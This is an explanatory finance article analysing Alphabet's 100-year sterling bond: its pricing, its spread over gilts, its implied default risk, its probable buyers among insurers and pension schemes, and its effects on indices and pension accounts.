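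Inflation in Britain is already above the Bank of England's 2% target. The Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose by 3.6% in the year to October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Inflation Climbs to 3.6% as Bank of England Sees Further Pressure* (2026) reports that the Bank's latest forecast is for inflation near 5% in the second quarter of 2027. If inflation were 5% for a single year in which buyers had expected 2%, every later payment would buy about 3% less than they had expected. The holder would recover this loss only if prices later rose more slowly than expected.

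The government sells index-linked gilts, whose interest and principal rise with retail prices. The 2126 notes have no such protection. Investors compare the yields of ordinary and index-linked gilts to find the break-even inflation rate, the average inflation rate at which both would earn the same. They use it as a rough guide to the inflation the market expects. But the longest gilt matures in 2073, so there is no such guide for the last 53 years of the 2126 notes.

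Past inflation is little help in forecasting prices over the next hundred years. According to official estimates compiled by the website *Historical UK inflation rates and price conversion calculator*, British prices rose by about 54% from 1826 to 1926, and then became 82 times higher by 2025. The second increase averages about 4.6% a year, so £100 kept since 1926 would buy in 2025 only what £1.22 bought in 1926. The Bank of England cautions that comparisons over such long periods are less accurate because the goods that households buy have changed so much, but even a large error would leave a very wide gap between the two periods' inflation rates.

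Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* found that long-term US bonds returned 4.6% a year from 1900 to 2025, or 1.6% after inflation, which averaged 2.9%. However, indices of this kind keep replacing old bonds with new ones, so their interest income catches up when inflation pushes yields higher. An investor who keeps the 2126 notes will receive £6.125 a year per £100 of face value, however high yields go. If British inflation averaged 4.6% again, that investor's real return would be about 1.5% a year.

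Inflation that costs the holder money benefits Alphabet, because its revenue should tend to rise with prices while its interest payments stay fixed. Global Finance quoted Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, who suggested that Alphabet may have chosen sterling partly because it expects the real value of its repayments to fall. Any lasting inflation will reduce that value, but the 6.125% coupon already compensates lenders for the inflation they expected, so Alphabet gains only if inflation turns out higher than they expected.

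## How was the bond priced, and what does its spread over gilts measure?

The buyers of the 2126 notes wanted compensation for inflation and extra yield for lending to a company. On 10 February, they and Alphabet agreed on a spread of 120 basis points over gilts. The size of the spread depends heavily on which gilt is used for comparison. It was only about 76 basis points over a gilt due in 2057, and no gilt has a term close to 100 years.

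### How the banks sold the notes

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Barclays, HSBC and NatWest ran the sterling sale, according to Gulf Times. In such a sale, banks and investors negotiate the spread first and set the price last, because gilt yields move throughout the day and a price fixed in the morning would soon be out of date.

The banks begin with first guidance, a spread higher than they expect to need. Investors reply with the amount they want, and some add the lowest spread they will accept. When orders far exceed the notes on offer, the banks lower the spread, which traders call tightening. Some investors then reduce or cancel their orders. The banks stop when a further cut would drive away too many of the buyers they want to keep. They add the final spread to the gilt's yield at that moment, work out the coupon and the price, and divide the notes among the bidders, a step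 called allocation. Bidders have no right to a proportional share, and banks usually favour investors they expect to hold the bond over those who may sell it quickly.

Alphabet's 40-year dollar notes, sold the day before, show how much tightening can save. Euronews (2026) reported that investors had first expected a spread of 1.2 percentage points over US government bonds, and MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026) listed a final spread of 0.95 percentage points. On $1.75 billion of notes, that quarter-point cut saves Alphabet about $4.4 million a year.

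For the 2126 notes, the banks added the final spread of 120 basis points to a gilt yield of 4.850%, which gave a yield of 6.05%. Companies commonly round the coupon down to an eighth of a percentage point and make up the difference by selling the bond slightly below face value, as Alphabet did. Each basis point of yield on £1 billion costs Alphabet about £100,000 a year.

The banks' fee was 0.7% of face value, or £7 million, which left Alphabet with about £990 million. Because the bond runs for 100 years, the fee adds only about 4 basis points to the yearly cost, compared with about 25 for the same percentage fee on a three-year bond.

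### How much demand was there?

Investors placed £9.5 billion of orders for the £1 billion of 2126 notes and about £30 billion for all five tranches, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet seeks to raise USD11b from additional bond sales*, which cited Bloomberg. GlobalCapital put the total at just under £30 billion and called it the largest non-gilt sterling order book. The 2126 notes drew almost a third of the orders but made up less than a fifth of the sale. City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears* reported that they had the most orders for their size of any sterling tranche.

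Investors may have ordered more of the notes than they wanted, so the £9.5 billion of orders is not a reliable measure of the cash available to buy them. An investor who wants £10 million and expects to receive a tenth of any order has a reason to ask for £100 million. As the order book grows, bidders expect smaller shares and have a reason to ask for even more. Earlier in the day, when the tranche was £750 million, orders stood at £5.75 billion, or 7.7 times its size, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alphabet issued a century-long pound bond for the first time* (2026). The banks then raised the size by a third, and orders rose by almost two thirds. New investors may have joined, but inflated orders would produce the same pattern.

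The £30 billion of orders for the whole sale also looks like more than investors could actually have bought. Nick Hayes of AXA IM told City AM that it exceeded all the senior sterling bonds companies had sold in 2025. Fund managers are unlikely to have had that much available to invest in one day.

Investors can place orders for free and withdraw them until the banks allocate the notes. A widely reported total may therefore include bids that investors withdrew after the banks tightened the spread. Gulf Times made this clear for the dollar sale by reporting that orders exceeded $100 billion "at its peak".

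Some orders may not come from outside investors. When Alphabet sold bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in November 2026, early orders of about US$5 billion included some from the banks arranging the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). A bank may want bonds for its own trading, but it also benefits when a sale it is running looks popular.

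Other demand is real but doesn't reflect investors' opinion of Alphabet. Funds that track an index of sterling corporate bonds need to hold a large new borrower's bonds roughly in proportion to its weight in the index. Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, expected this demand to support the sterling sale.

Trading after the sale is a better test of demand than the order book, because investors who still want the bond then have to pay for it. If most of the £8.5 billion of unfilled orders had been firm at 120 basis points, disappointed bidders should have pushed the price up quickly. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM that the notes were not trading at a notable premium and described demand as "solid rather than exceptional". GlobalCapital thought the unfilled orders might represent buyers still eager for the notes.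 The weak early trading supports Venizelos's view, although the banks may also have tightened the spread so well that they left little profit for anyone.

A large order book also does not mean that borrowing is cheap. Alphabet's $17.5 billion dollar sale in November 2025 attracted about $90 billion of orders, or 5.1 times its size, according to The Financial Gazette's *Alphabet plans tech's first 100-year bond* (2026). In August 2026 it sold another $25 billion and received about $115 billion of orders, a similar ratio of 4.6, but it had to pay higher yields (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). Demand for a bond can be strong at one yield and weak at a slightly lower one, and the orders received at the first yield do not show how many would remain at the second.

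### One bond, two spreads

The banks measured the 100-year bond's spread of 120 basis points over the yield on the 1.125% gilt due in October 2073, the longest-dated gilt. They priced the 2058 notes against a gilt due in 2057, which yielded 5.291%. The table compares both Alphabet bonds with both gilts, using yields compounded half-yearly.

| | Yield | Difference from 2073 gilt | Difference from 2057 gilt |
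|---|---|---|---|
| Gilt due 2073 | 4.850% | – | −44 basis points |
| Gilt due 2057 | 5.291% | +44 | – |
| 2058 notes | about 5.89% | about +104 | about +60 |
| 2126 notes | 6.050% | +120 | +76 |

The 120 basis points therefore have three parts. About 60 are what Alphabet paid over gilts to borrow for 32 years. Another 16 are the extra yield on the 2126 notes compared with the 2058 notes. The remaining 44 are the difference in yield between two gilts, which is unrelated to Alphabet.

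News reports gave different spreads for the same yield because they compared it with different gilts. Semafor put the spread at 1.2 percentage points, and said this was less than the spread over government bonds that the average American pays on a 30-year mortgage. City AM wrote that the notes yielded just 0.7 percentage points more than the 30-year gilt.

The choice of gilt also affects how the spread moves later. If pension funds buy more of the 2073 gilt and push its yield down, the spread on the 2126 notes widens, even if the notes have not fallen in price and investors' opinion of Alphabet has not changed.

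### Why does the 2073 gilt yield so little?

Lenders usually want a higher yield for a longer loan, but the 2073 gilt yielded less than gilts that mature 16 years earlier, partly because of its low 1⅛% coupon. The government first sold it in February 2022, when interest rates were very low, at £93.891 per £100 of face value and a yield of 1.2872% (UK Debt Management Office, *Syndicated launch of £4.25 billion of 1⅛% Treasury Gilt 2073*, 2022). By June the yield had risen to 2.6358%, and the government sold more of the gilt at £57.626 (UK Debt Management Office, *Syndicated re-opening of £5.5 billion of 1⅛% Treasury Gilt 2073*, 2022). At a yield of 4.850%, it costs about £31.

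A buyer at that price receives £1.125 a year and then £100 in 2073. The final payment accounts for about a third of the gilt's value, compared with 0.26% for the 2126 notes. As a result, the gilt has a Macaulay duration of about 26 years, against 17 for the 2126 notes, although it matures more than 50 years sooner.

FT Alphaville's *Our kinky curve* gives two reasons why investors pay more for low-coupon gilts. Institutions like their greater convexity. The Debt Management Office, which borrows for the government, also adds little to the supply of gilts with very low coupons, because it tends to sell more of those with coupons close to current yields.

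The same effect appears elsewhere among long gilts. Monevator's *The mysterious case of Treasury 2061* describes a low-coupon gilt due in 2061 that yielded nearly 40 basis points less than gilts maturing on either side of it. The low coupon is a likelier explanation for that gap than the maturity. The gap is close to the 44 basis point difference in yield between the gilts due in 2057 and 2073.

Private investors also have a tax reason to prefer low coupons. They pay income tax on gilt interest outside tax-free accounts, but no capital gains tax on the rise in price, as the investment platform interactive investor explains. This probably matters less for the 2073 gilt, since few private savers want to wait that long and pension funds pay no tax on either.

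Scarcity adds to the effect of the coupon. A pension scheme that owes money in 50 years' time can protect itself against changes in interest rates by owning a gilt that pays out at about the same time, and only the 2073 gilt does. Aberdeen Investments' *Ultra-long gilts are under pension scheme scrutiny* (2025) calls such buyers "price agnostic" because they need the gilt whatever it yields. The government has added very little to the supply. In April 2025, according to Aberdeen, a single government payment due in 50 years yielded nearly one percentage point less than one due in 30 years, compared with a usual gap of about 0.2 points.

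If scarcity explains much of the gilt's low yield, part of the 120-basis-point spread reflects the premium pension schemes pay for the gilt rather than compensation for lending to Alphabet.

### Why is there no 100-year gilt?

Alphabet's bankers had to price the bond against a 47-year gilt because the government has chosen not to issue a 100-year one. When the government consulted on very long gilts in 2004, Wiseman, who then worked for a hedge fund, urged it to sell one of 98 or 99 years. He calculated that at a 4.5% yield, a 99-year gilt would have a duration only about 11% longer than that of a 50-year gilt. He also argued that companies have to pay extra to borrow for longer than the longest gilt, because buyers have no comparable gilt to judge the bonds against. Neither that consultation nor another in 2012 led to a 100-year gilt.

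Many British pension schemes have closed to new members and now need fewer long gilts each year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies forecast that the average maturity of newly sold gilts would fall below 10 years in 2025–26, from more than 20 in 2016–17.

Barry Jones, chief investment officer at the pensions consultancy Isio, said in Gerrard's article for Pensions Expert that the spread on Alphabet's 100-year bond was hard to work out without an equivalent risk-free asset. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because the last gilt matures in 2073 and the bond in 2126. But interest due before the last gilt matures accounts for about 94% of the bond's price, so the problem is smaller than the 53-year gap suggests.

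An investor can estimate the spread more accurately by comparing each payment with the government yield for the same year. Alphabet's three-year notes paid 45 basis points over a gilt yielding roughly 3.6%, so the earliest coupons on the 2126 notes should be compared with yields much lower than 5.291%. This raises the average spread above 76 basis points. For coupons due after 2073, the investor has to assume a government yield. The average spread is probably between 76 and 120 basis points. It will be near the top of that range for a buyer who accepts the 2073 gilt's price as the true value of safe money in fifty years, and nearer the bottom for one who thinks scarcity has distorted that price.

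Some valuers already leave out the longest maturities. Aberdeen Investments notes that the Bank of England's yield curves stop at 40 years, and suggests that pension schemes could do the same. In its example, this raised the average yield on a scheme's liabilities only from 5.06% to 5.09%. Stopping at 40 years matters more for the 2126 notes, because payments after 2066 account for 30% of their duration.

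For an investor who cares mainly about daily price changes, the 30-year gilt is the more natural comparison. Piers Ronan, a banker at Truist Securities, told Reuters that the century bond's duration risk was not much higher than a 30-year bond's, RTÉ reported. The 2073 gilt's price moves much more when yields change.

### Sixteen basis points for 68 more years

Comparing the 2126 notes with the 2058 notes does not require choosing a gilt. The borrower, currency and day of sale were the same, so the 16 basis point difference in yield is the extra return lenders wanted for the later maturity. The coupons differ by 25 basis points, which overstates the difference in yield because Alphabet's banks rounded the coupon down by more on the 2058 notes. A yield of about 5.89% implies that they sold those notes at roughly £98.50 per £100.

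Sixteen basis points of extra spread seems very little for another 68 years of uncertainty. In dollars, Alphabet paid 12 basis points more for 40 years than for 30, according to the spreads MNI listed. Wiseman's argument that companies pay extra to borrow beyond the maturity of the longest-dated gilt would suggest a larger gap in sterling.

However, the 16 basis points apply to the whole bond, while the extra risk applies only to payments after 2058, which make up about 15% of its price. If lenders value the first 32 coupons on the 2126 notes at the 2058 notes' yield of 5.98% a year, those coupons are worth £86.48 of the £99.73 price. The other £13.26 pays for everything Alphabet owes after February 2058. At 5.98% a year, that grows to about £85 by then, which is in effect the price the buyer has agreed to pay in 2058 for a bond with 68 years left. At that price, the bond yields about 7.2%.

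Lenders therefore asked for about 1.2 percentage points more for the years after 2058 than for the years before, treating the later years as riskier. This estimate is rough because a single yield does not value every payment exactly, but the rate it implies for the later years is close to the 7.5% at which the longer loan would start to save Alphabet money.

The sterling spreads rose less with maturity than the dollar spreads did. Alphabet paid 27 basis points over government bonds to borrow dollars for three years and 83 to borrow them for thirty. It paid 45 to borrow sterling for three years and about 60 for thirty-two. The company's chance of defaulting does not depend on the currency, so the difference must come from supply and demand in each bond market. Sterling buyers seem to have been unusually keen on long maturities.

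### What does the spread imply about default?

Investors often convert a spread into a probability of default. If a company has a 2% chance of defaulting in the next year, and lenders would recover 40% of what it owes them, their expected loss for the year is 2% of 60%, or 1.2%. A spread of 120 basis points exactly covers that loss.

Turning this around gives the formula in SnapFi's *Implied default probability*, a guide to the calculation:

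yearly default intensity = spread / (1 − recovery)

The default intensity is the rate at which defaults arrive among companies that have not yet defaulted. If it stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without a default is

*e*^(−intensity × *T*)

where *e* is about 2.718. For a spread of 120 basis points and a 40% recovery, the intensity is 0.012 / 0.6, or 2% a year, and the chance of surviving 100 years is *e*⁻², or 13.5%. A spread of 76 basis points gives an intensity of about 1.27%.

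| Years without default | Spread of 120 basis points | Spread of 76 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 30 | 55% | 68% |
| 50 | 37% | 53% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 28% |

Changing only the gilt used for comparison doubles the implied chance that Alphabet reaches 2126 without defaulting. That chance also depends on the assumed recovery. At a spread of 120 basis points, a recovery of 20% would raise it to 22%, and a recovery of 60% would lower it to 5%. A higher recovery lowers it because, if lenders expect to lose less in a default, the same spread implies a higher chance of default.

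Lenders have historically received much more than compensation for their average losses, so none of these numbers is a forecast. *The credit spread puzzle* (Amato and Remolona, 2003) reports that from 1997 to 2003, bonds with three to five years left and a BBB rating, several grades below Alphabet's, paid an average spread of about 170 basis points. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, later noted that defaults on the same bonds cost investors an average of 20 basis points a year.

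*Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, a paper in the Review of Finance, gives two reasons for such gaps, using insurance against a company's default as its example. Companies tend to default in recessions, when investors are also losing money on their other holdings, so investors charge extra to bear that risk. They also charge extra for assets that may be hard to trade. Both reasons apply to corporate bonds, and a £1 billion bond with an unusual maturity is harder to sell than a gilt.

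Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that the default probability implied by the price of a seven-year A-rated bond was almost ten times the historical one. If the same ratio held for the 2126 notes, an implied default probability of 2% a year would correspond to an actual 0.2%, and the chance of surviving a century would be 82% instead of 13.5%. The 82% is no better a forecast, because a ratio from seven-year bonds is a poor guide to a hundred years and few companies keep a high rating for that long. But the same price is compatible with both figures, which is a good reason not to infer either from it.

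A fixed ratio would not correct the estimate either, because a company's spread can double while its chance of default stays the same. In *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2018) compared the cost of insuring against corporate defaults with expected losses, and found that the typical premium for each unit of expected loss varied more than tenfold over time and was highest in periods of general distress.

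The formula is also least reliable over long periods, as SnapFi warns. A constant default intensity means that Alphabet, if it survives until 2125, is as likely to default that year as in 2027. Nobody has evidence for this assumption, and the bond's price provides hardly any, because payments due in the 22nd century account for only 1.2% of it.

### Do buyers need to believe in Alphabet in 2126?

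If Alphabet paid every coupon through February 2066 and then nothing more, an investor would lose 60 years of interest and the £100 of principal. Discounted at the 2057 gilt's yield, which is 5.36% when compounded yearly, the first 40 coupons are worth £100.10, slightly more than the £99.73 purchase price. The 2126 notes would therefore still earn at least as much as the gilt. For the notes to match the 2073 gilt's lower yield, Alphabet would need to pay coupons only until 2060.

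That is still a long time to trust a technology company. Wallstreetcn reports that Song Jin Lee, a credit strategist at HSBC, told Bloomberg the AI industry was hard to predict even five years ahead. But an investor doesn't need a view about the next century to have one about the next few decades.

Many buyers will not hold the bond even that long. The Financial Gazette reported that Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, expected that whoever assesses the bond today would probably not be there when it is repaid. GlobalCapital argued that buyers may not all believe Alphabet will survive for 100 years, but do believe they can later sell the notes to someone who does. The next buyer does not need that belief either, because someone who buys in 2036 can make much the same calculation as the buyers of 2026 and ask whether Alphabet is likely to pay until the 2070s.

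Investors who rely on reselling the bond can lose money long before Alphabet misses a payment, because the price will fall if other investors come to doubt the company and demand a higher yield.

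## Who buys 100-year corporate debt, and who wanted this bond?

Alphabet and its banks do not appear to have published who received the 2126 notes, so every account of the buyers is inferred from who had reason to want them. Most accounts name British pension funds and life insurers as the likely buyers. RTÉ reported solid demand for ultra-long bonds from both groups and from endowments. The Daily Economy quotes Tasos Vossos of Bloomberg, who wrote that pension funds and insurers had made sterling a "go-to venue" for long-term borrowing.

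Some pension advisers doubt that the notes suit pension funds, and official figures partly support that view. There is a stronger case that the notes suit insurers, whose business and regulator both give them reasons to buy long corporate bonds.

### How an insurer matches its promises

With an annuity, a customer pays an insurer a lump sum and receives an income for life. Suppose an insurer's annuities will cost it £10 million a year for the next 30 years. (Real payments would shrink gradually as customers died.) At an interest rate of 5%, it needs £153.7 million today to make those payments. If rates fall to 4%, it needs £172.9 million, because the money it has set aside will earn less.

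An insurer that had kept the £153.7 million in short-term deposits would now be £19.2 million short. One that had used liability matching, buying bonds that paid £10 million in each of the 30 years, would have no shortfall, because its bonds would also have risen to £172.9 million. They would still produce the cash when the pensioners needed it.

Many investors use a looser version, in which assets and liabilities have the same duration but different payment dates. A small change in interest rates then moves the value of both by about the same amount. Their values can still diverge if rates change a lot, or if long-term rates move differently from short-term rates.

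The 2126 notes suit this looser version better than exact matching. To cover £10 million a year with their coupons, the insurer would need notes with a face value of about £163 million. After 30 years it would have no pensioners left to pay, but its notes would have 70 years to run. Of every £99.73 it spent on the notes, £16.68 would have bought payments due after 2056, which it would no longer need. It would have to sell the notes at whatever price investors would then pay. This is less of a problem for an insurer that keeps selling annuities, since it can use the later coupons to pay later customers.

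### What do the insurance rules reward?

British insurers must hold enough assets to cover the present value of what they owe, plus a safety margin. They normally calculate that value using a risk-free interest rate. Under a rule called the matching adjustment, an insurer whose assets closely match its liabilities can add part of its bonds' spread to that rate. The higher rate lowers the present value of its liabilities and so increases its capital.

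The Prudential Regulation Authority explains the reasoning in *Solvency II* (2026), an update to its guidance for insurers that was not yet in effect when published in July. Part of a bond's spread compensates investors for defaults, and part for the risk of having to sell at a bad time. An insurer that holds its bonds to maturity, and receives cash from them when its annuities fall due, faces little risk of a forced sale. The regulator therefore sets aside a portion of the spread, called the fundamental spread, to cover at least the expected losses from defaults and downgrades, and lets the insurer count the rest.

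In the example above, bonds that yield 6.2% and pay £10 million a year for 30 years would cost £134.8 million. If the insurer discounted its annuities at a risk-free rate of 5%, it would have to value them at £153.7 million and find £18.9 million of other assets to fill the gap. If the fundamental spread is 0.4 percentage points, the insurer can add the other 0.8 points of its 1.2-point spread to the discount rate, making it 5.8%. Its liabilities then fall to £140.6 million, and the gap shrinks to £5.8 million.

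The adjustment makes bonds that are hard to sell more attractive to insurers than to most other investors. A fund whose clients can withdraw their money at any time needs the extra yield on such bonds as compensation, while an insurer with matched liabilities can treat much of it as profit. The 2126 notes count as hard to sell, since only £1 billion of them exist and Marcus Ashworth expected them to trade very little, as he wrote in the Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished.

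Insurers also have a reason to want Alphabet's debt in pounds, because their assets must produce cash in the same currency as their annuities. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets them combine a foreign-currency bond with a currency swap, but a sterling bond avoids the cost of the swap.

Alphabet's right to redeem the notes early reduces the benefit. The rules limit the share of the portfolio that can have payments the borrower can change, and an insurer that lost its coupons in 2040 would need enough compensation to replace them. The rules also reduce the benefit by setting the fundamental spread on a corporate bond at no less than 35% of the 30-year average spread on similar bonds. GlobalCapital reported that spreads in February were at record lows or at levels last seen before the 2008 financial crisis, so this minimum would have taken up an unusually large share of the spread on offer.

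### Why insurers are the likeliest buyers

UK life insurers already lend heavily to companies, according to NIESR (2024), a British economic research institute. They are also taking over more pension promises through buyouts and buy-ins. In a buyout, an employer pays an insurer to take on its pension scheme permanently. In a buy-in, the scheme keeps its members but buys an annuity policy that covers their pensions. Annuities reached a record of almost 13% of scheme assets in March 2025, according to the Pension Protection Fund (2025), which pays pensions when an employer fails.

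These deals change which bonds investors want. Pension schemes usually own a lot of gilts, which earn little or no spread and so bring an insurer little benefit from the matching adjustment. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) assumes that insurers keep only a third of the gilts they receive in a buyout. Corporate bonds are an obvious replacement, but GlobalCapital says long-dated ones are in short supply in sterling.

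None of this proves that insurers bought the 2126 notes, and at least one insurer had doubts about the maturity. Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at Phoenix Group, told City AM that 100 years was far beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon". An insurer could agree and still buy the notes, because coupons due within 30 years account for more than four fifths of the price.

Ashworth thought reinsurers, which insure other insurers, were even more likely buyers than life insurers. He wrote that they need much longer duration and that such bonds greatly reduce the capital they must hold under EU rules. But he wrote this in the week of the sale and named no reinsurer that had bought the notes. Needing long duration is also a weak reason to choose this bond, since the 2073 gilt has a duration about nine years longer.

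### Do pension schemes need a 100-year bond?

A defined-benefit scheme promises its members pensions based on their salaries and years of service. Like an annuity insurer, it owes an income for decades and can use long bonds to match those payments.

Rob Skelton, head of investment research at the pensions consultancy First Actuarial, told Gerrard that the 2126 notes were not a very good fit. The youngest members of most schemes are about 50 and nobody new is joining, so in 100 years there will be no one left to pay. The Pension Protection Fund's figures for the schemes it protects show how far this decline has gone:

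| | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of schemes | 7,751 | 4,840 |
| Members | 14.0 million | 8.6 million |
| Members still building up a pension | 3.6 million | about 0.7 million |
| Schemes open to new members | 43% | 4% |
| Share of assets in bonds | 28% | 71% |
| Share of assets in equities | 61% | 15% |

Skelton is right about the dates, but they matter less than they seem to. A member who is 50 now and lives to 100 will draw a pension until 2076. Payments due by then account for 95% of the price of the 2126 notes, so only about 5% of what the scheme spends on them would buy payments that arrive after it has nobody to pay.

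The 100-year notes' duration of 17 years also suits pension schemes. NIESR put the duration of schemes' liabilities at 15 to 25 years in early 2024 and expected it to fall by about four years by 2027, and 17 years is within both the old range and the new one. However, a scheme could get a duration of about 15 years from the 2058 notes without holding a 100-year bond, and would give up only 16 basis points of yield.

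Inflation is a bigger problem because many schemes promise pensions that rise with prices, while the 2126 notes pay the same £6.125 every year. A scheme that bought them would still need index-linked gilts or inflation swaps to cover those increases. A scheme that expects to pass its members to an insurer in a few years also has little reason to buy a bond that is hard to sell, unless it knows the insurer will accept it as part of the payment.

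Barry Jones of Isio found Alphabet's shorter bonds more interesting, partly because he thought their risk and value were easier to assess. He told Gerrard that credit analysis of the 100-year bond was quite hard because nobody can know what the world will look like in 2126. He thought the high coupon might attract some schemes that wanted income. But most schemes hold the bonds they buy and trade little, and he expected few to rush to buy this one.

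Even if Skelton and Jones are right about nearly every scheme in the country, the few remaining schemes could still have bought half the notes. The Pension Protection Fund reports that schemes have a combined surplus of £214 billion and assets worth 125% of liabilities, which implies total assets of a little over £1 trillion. Bonds and similar assets make up 71% of that, or about £760 billion, and the entire issue of 2126 notes equals 0.13% of those holdings.

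Skelton made an exception for local authority schemes, which still admit new members and will owe pensions well into the next century. Their horizon suits a century bond better than anyone else's in the pensions industry. But the OBR says they hold a smaller share of their assets in gilts than private schemes do, which suggests they have less need for bonds to match the pensions they owe.

The decline of the closed schemes matters more to investors who plan to resell the notes. The OBR projects that gilts held by defined-benefit schemes and insurers will fall from 26.7% of GDP in 2024–25 to 5.6% in 2073–74. Nearly all of the fall comes from closed schemes, whose holdings drop from 20.0% of GDP to less than 0.1%. Newer pension plans, in which savers build up individual pots, would replace only about 12% of the lost demand.

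These projections are for gilts and depend on how long people live and how schemes invest, but the pension sector's holdings at least halve as a share of GDP in every scenario the OBR tested. Closed schemes will presumably sell their long corporate bonds too, so anyone selling the 2126 notes in 2046 will find fewer pension funds willing to buy.

### Endowments and traders

A university or charity that lives off an endowment has no final payment date, so it can use a 100-year income, but a fixed coupon doesn't keep up with the rising cost of wages and buildings, which make up most of its spending. Endowments also have no equivalent of the matching adjustment. Oxford University and the Wellcome Trust, two British institutions with large endowments, have themselves sold sterling century bonds.

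GlobalCapital suggested that some buyers wanted to sell the 2126 notes at a profit if interest rates fell. If yields fell by one percentage point, the notes would gain about 19%, but the 2073 gilt would gain about 31% and is easier to sell. A trader might still prefer the notes because they yield 1.2 percentage points more, or because Alphabet's spread might narrow. Convexity would not justify choosing the notes, because a low-coupon gilt has more of it.

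Ashworth described a less speculative strategy called a barbell. A manager who wants a certain duration combines ten-year bonds, which are easy to trade, with some ultra-long ones, and avoids the less liquid maturities in between. The strategy works best when a small amount of the ultra-long bond adds a lot of duration, but the high coupon on the 2126 notes prevents that. To match the duration of a 20-year bond on the same terms, the manager would have to put about 45% of the money in the notes, compared with 54% if using a 40-year bond instead. When Austria sold its 0.85% century bond, the equivalent share was about 15%.

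### Fewer long gilts

Alphabet sold its notes while the UK government was cutting back its long-term borrowing. In March 2025 the UK Debt Management Office said that conventional gilts of more than 15 years would make up 13% of its sales in the coming year, down from nearly 20% and the lowest share since 1990, according to a Reuters report on Zawya. HM Treasury's *Debt Management Report 2026-27* (2026) reduced the planned share again, to 9.1%, or £23.0 billion. It left another £30.5 billion unallocated, which could go to gilts of any length.

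The second cut came three weeks after Alphabet's sale, so it can't have influenced the buyers directly, but they had already seen the first. Investors who could no longer get enough long gilts may have turned to Alphabet instead.

A problem with that explanation is that HM Treasury says it reduced long gilt sales partly because investors, especially pension funds, wanted fewer of them. If supply falls only because demand has fallen, there is no shortage. The Institute for Fiscal Studies also found that demand for long gilts had waned. Banks and other British financial institutions were buying more gilts, but mainly those maturing in less than 15 years.

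However, long gilts and long corporate bonds are only partial substitutes. As pension schemes transfer their obligations to insurers, demand for long gilts can weaken while demand for long bonds that yield more than gilts stays strong. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general shortage of long debt does, and it makes insurers more plausible as the main buyers.

Alphabet was a large new supplier of long-dated sterling bonds. Three of its sterling tranches had maturities of more than 15 years. Together they raised £3.5 billion, equal to 15% of the long conventional gilts that the government planned to sell in 2026–27.

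### Index followers

A bond index is a list of bonds that meet published criteria. Tracker funds copy it, but it also influences many managers who choose their own bonds. Their clients compare the results with an index, so a manager who leaves out a large borrower risks falling behind the index.

Gerrard reports that in a single day, Alphabet's sale made it the fifth-largest investment-grade corporate issuer in the UK. (Investment grade covers the safer credit ratings, from AAA to BBB−.) The £5.5 billion it raised was more than a tenth of what companies borrow in sterling bonds in a typical year. Alphabet being American made no difference, because the criteria in S&P Global's *iBoxx GBP Custom Indices Methodology* include a bond's currency, rating, size and remaining life, but not the borrower's home country.

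A City trader quoted in City AM's *Will Alphabet's century bond start a new trend?* said managers were under pressure to buy because Alphabet had become such a large part of the index so quickly that a manager who bought nothing would be "underweight everything relative to everyone else".

That is a good reason to buy some of Alphabet's sterling debt, but not necessarily the 2126 notes. A manager can get the right amount of Alphabet debt, and nearly the right duration, by holding more of the 2058 notes. The few public holdings are consistent with this. justETF's *Alphabet, 5.875% 13feb2058, GBP* lists 69 exchange-traded funds that own the 2058 notes, and its *Alphabet, 5.5% 13nov2041, GBP* lists 57 that own the 2041 notes. There seems to be no similar list for the 2126 notes.

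The missing list is weak evidence because exchange-traded funds own only a small part of the market, and insurers and pension schemes rarely publish every bond they hold. The amounts are also small. The fund with the largest share of its money in the 2058 notes has 0.62% of its roughly €45 million in them, or less than €300,000.

Alphabet's size creates a risk for pension schemes that invest through tracker funds. Tim Marklew, a partner at the pensions consultancy LCP, told Gerrard that Alphabet could weigh so heavily in a tracker of bonds with more than 15 years left that a fall in its bonds would distort the figures for the whole long-dated market. Its weight has since dropped because the 2041 notes, which mature on 13 November of that year, passed below 15 years in November 2026. That left £2.25 billion of Alphabet's notes in that part of the market.

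### The effect on pension accounts

The sale also affected companies that never considered buying the notes. A company with a defined-benefit scheme reports the present value of its pension promises in its annual accounts, using a discount rate taken from the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, generally those rated around AA. Few borrowers rated that highly sell long bonds in sterling, so LCP expected Alphabet's arrival to change the rates that companies use (*Pensions Bulletin 2026/07*, 2026).

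Marklew said that before the sale, pension schemes had been guessing what a high-quality 100-year corporate bond would yield. He thought the notes had raised yields, which lowers the reported value of pensions, but he didn't expect a huge effect.

A rough calculation supports him. PwC's *Pensions accounting trends* (2026) estimates that a change of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate moves the liabilities of a typical £500 million scheme by about £7 million. If Alphabet's notes made up a tenth of the bonds a company uses to set its rate, and yielded 0.2 points more than the others, they would raise the average yield by 0.02 points and reduce the scheme's reported liabilities by about £1.4 million, or 0.3%. The exact figure depends on the company's method, and LCP notes that companies and auditors use several.

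Ordinary market movements matter far more. According to PwC, the yield on an index of AA-rated sterling bonds over 15 years rose from 5.57% at the end of December to 6.15% at the end of March. On the same estimate, that rise would reduce the liabilities of a £500 million scheme by about £40 million. Wider credit spreads accounted for more than 0.2 percentage points of the rise. Alphabet's entry may have widened spreads a little, but PwC doesn't mention the company.

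A higher discount rate doesn't change what pensioners receive, but it can make a buyout cheaper, because insurers also use corporate bond yields to set their prices. This matters to schemes that can't yet afford a buyout. In March 2025, the schemes that the Pension Protection Fund covers were £47.2 billion short of the cost of insuring all their pensions. Skelton told Gerrard that Alphabet's own effect on yields had been marginal, but that if other companies also issued sterling bonds, those could affect buyout prices too.

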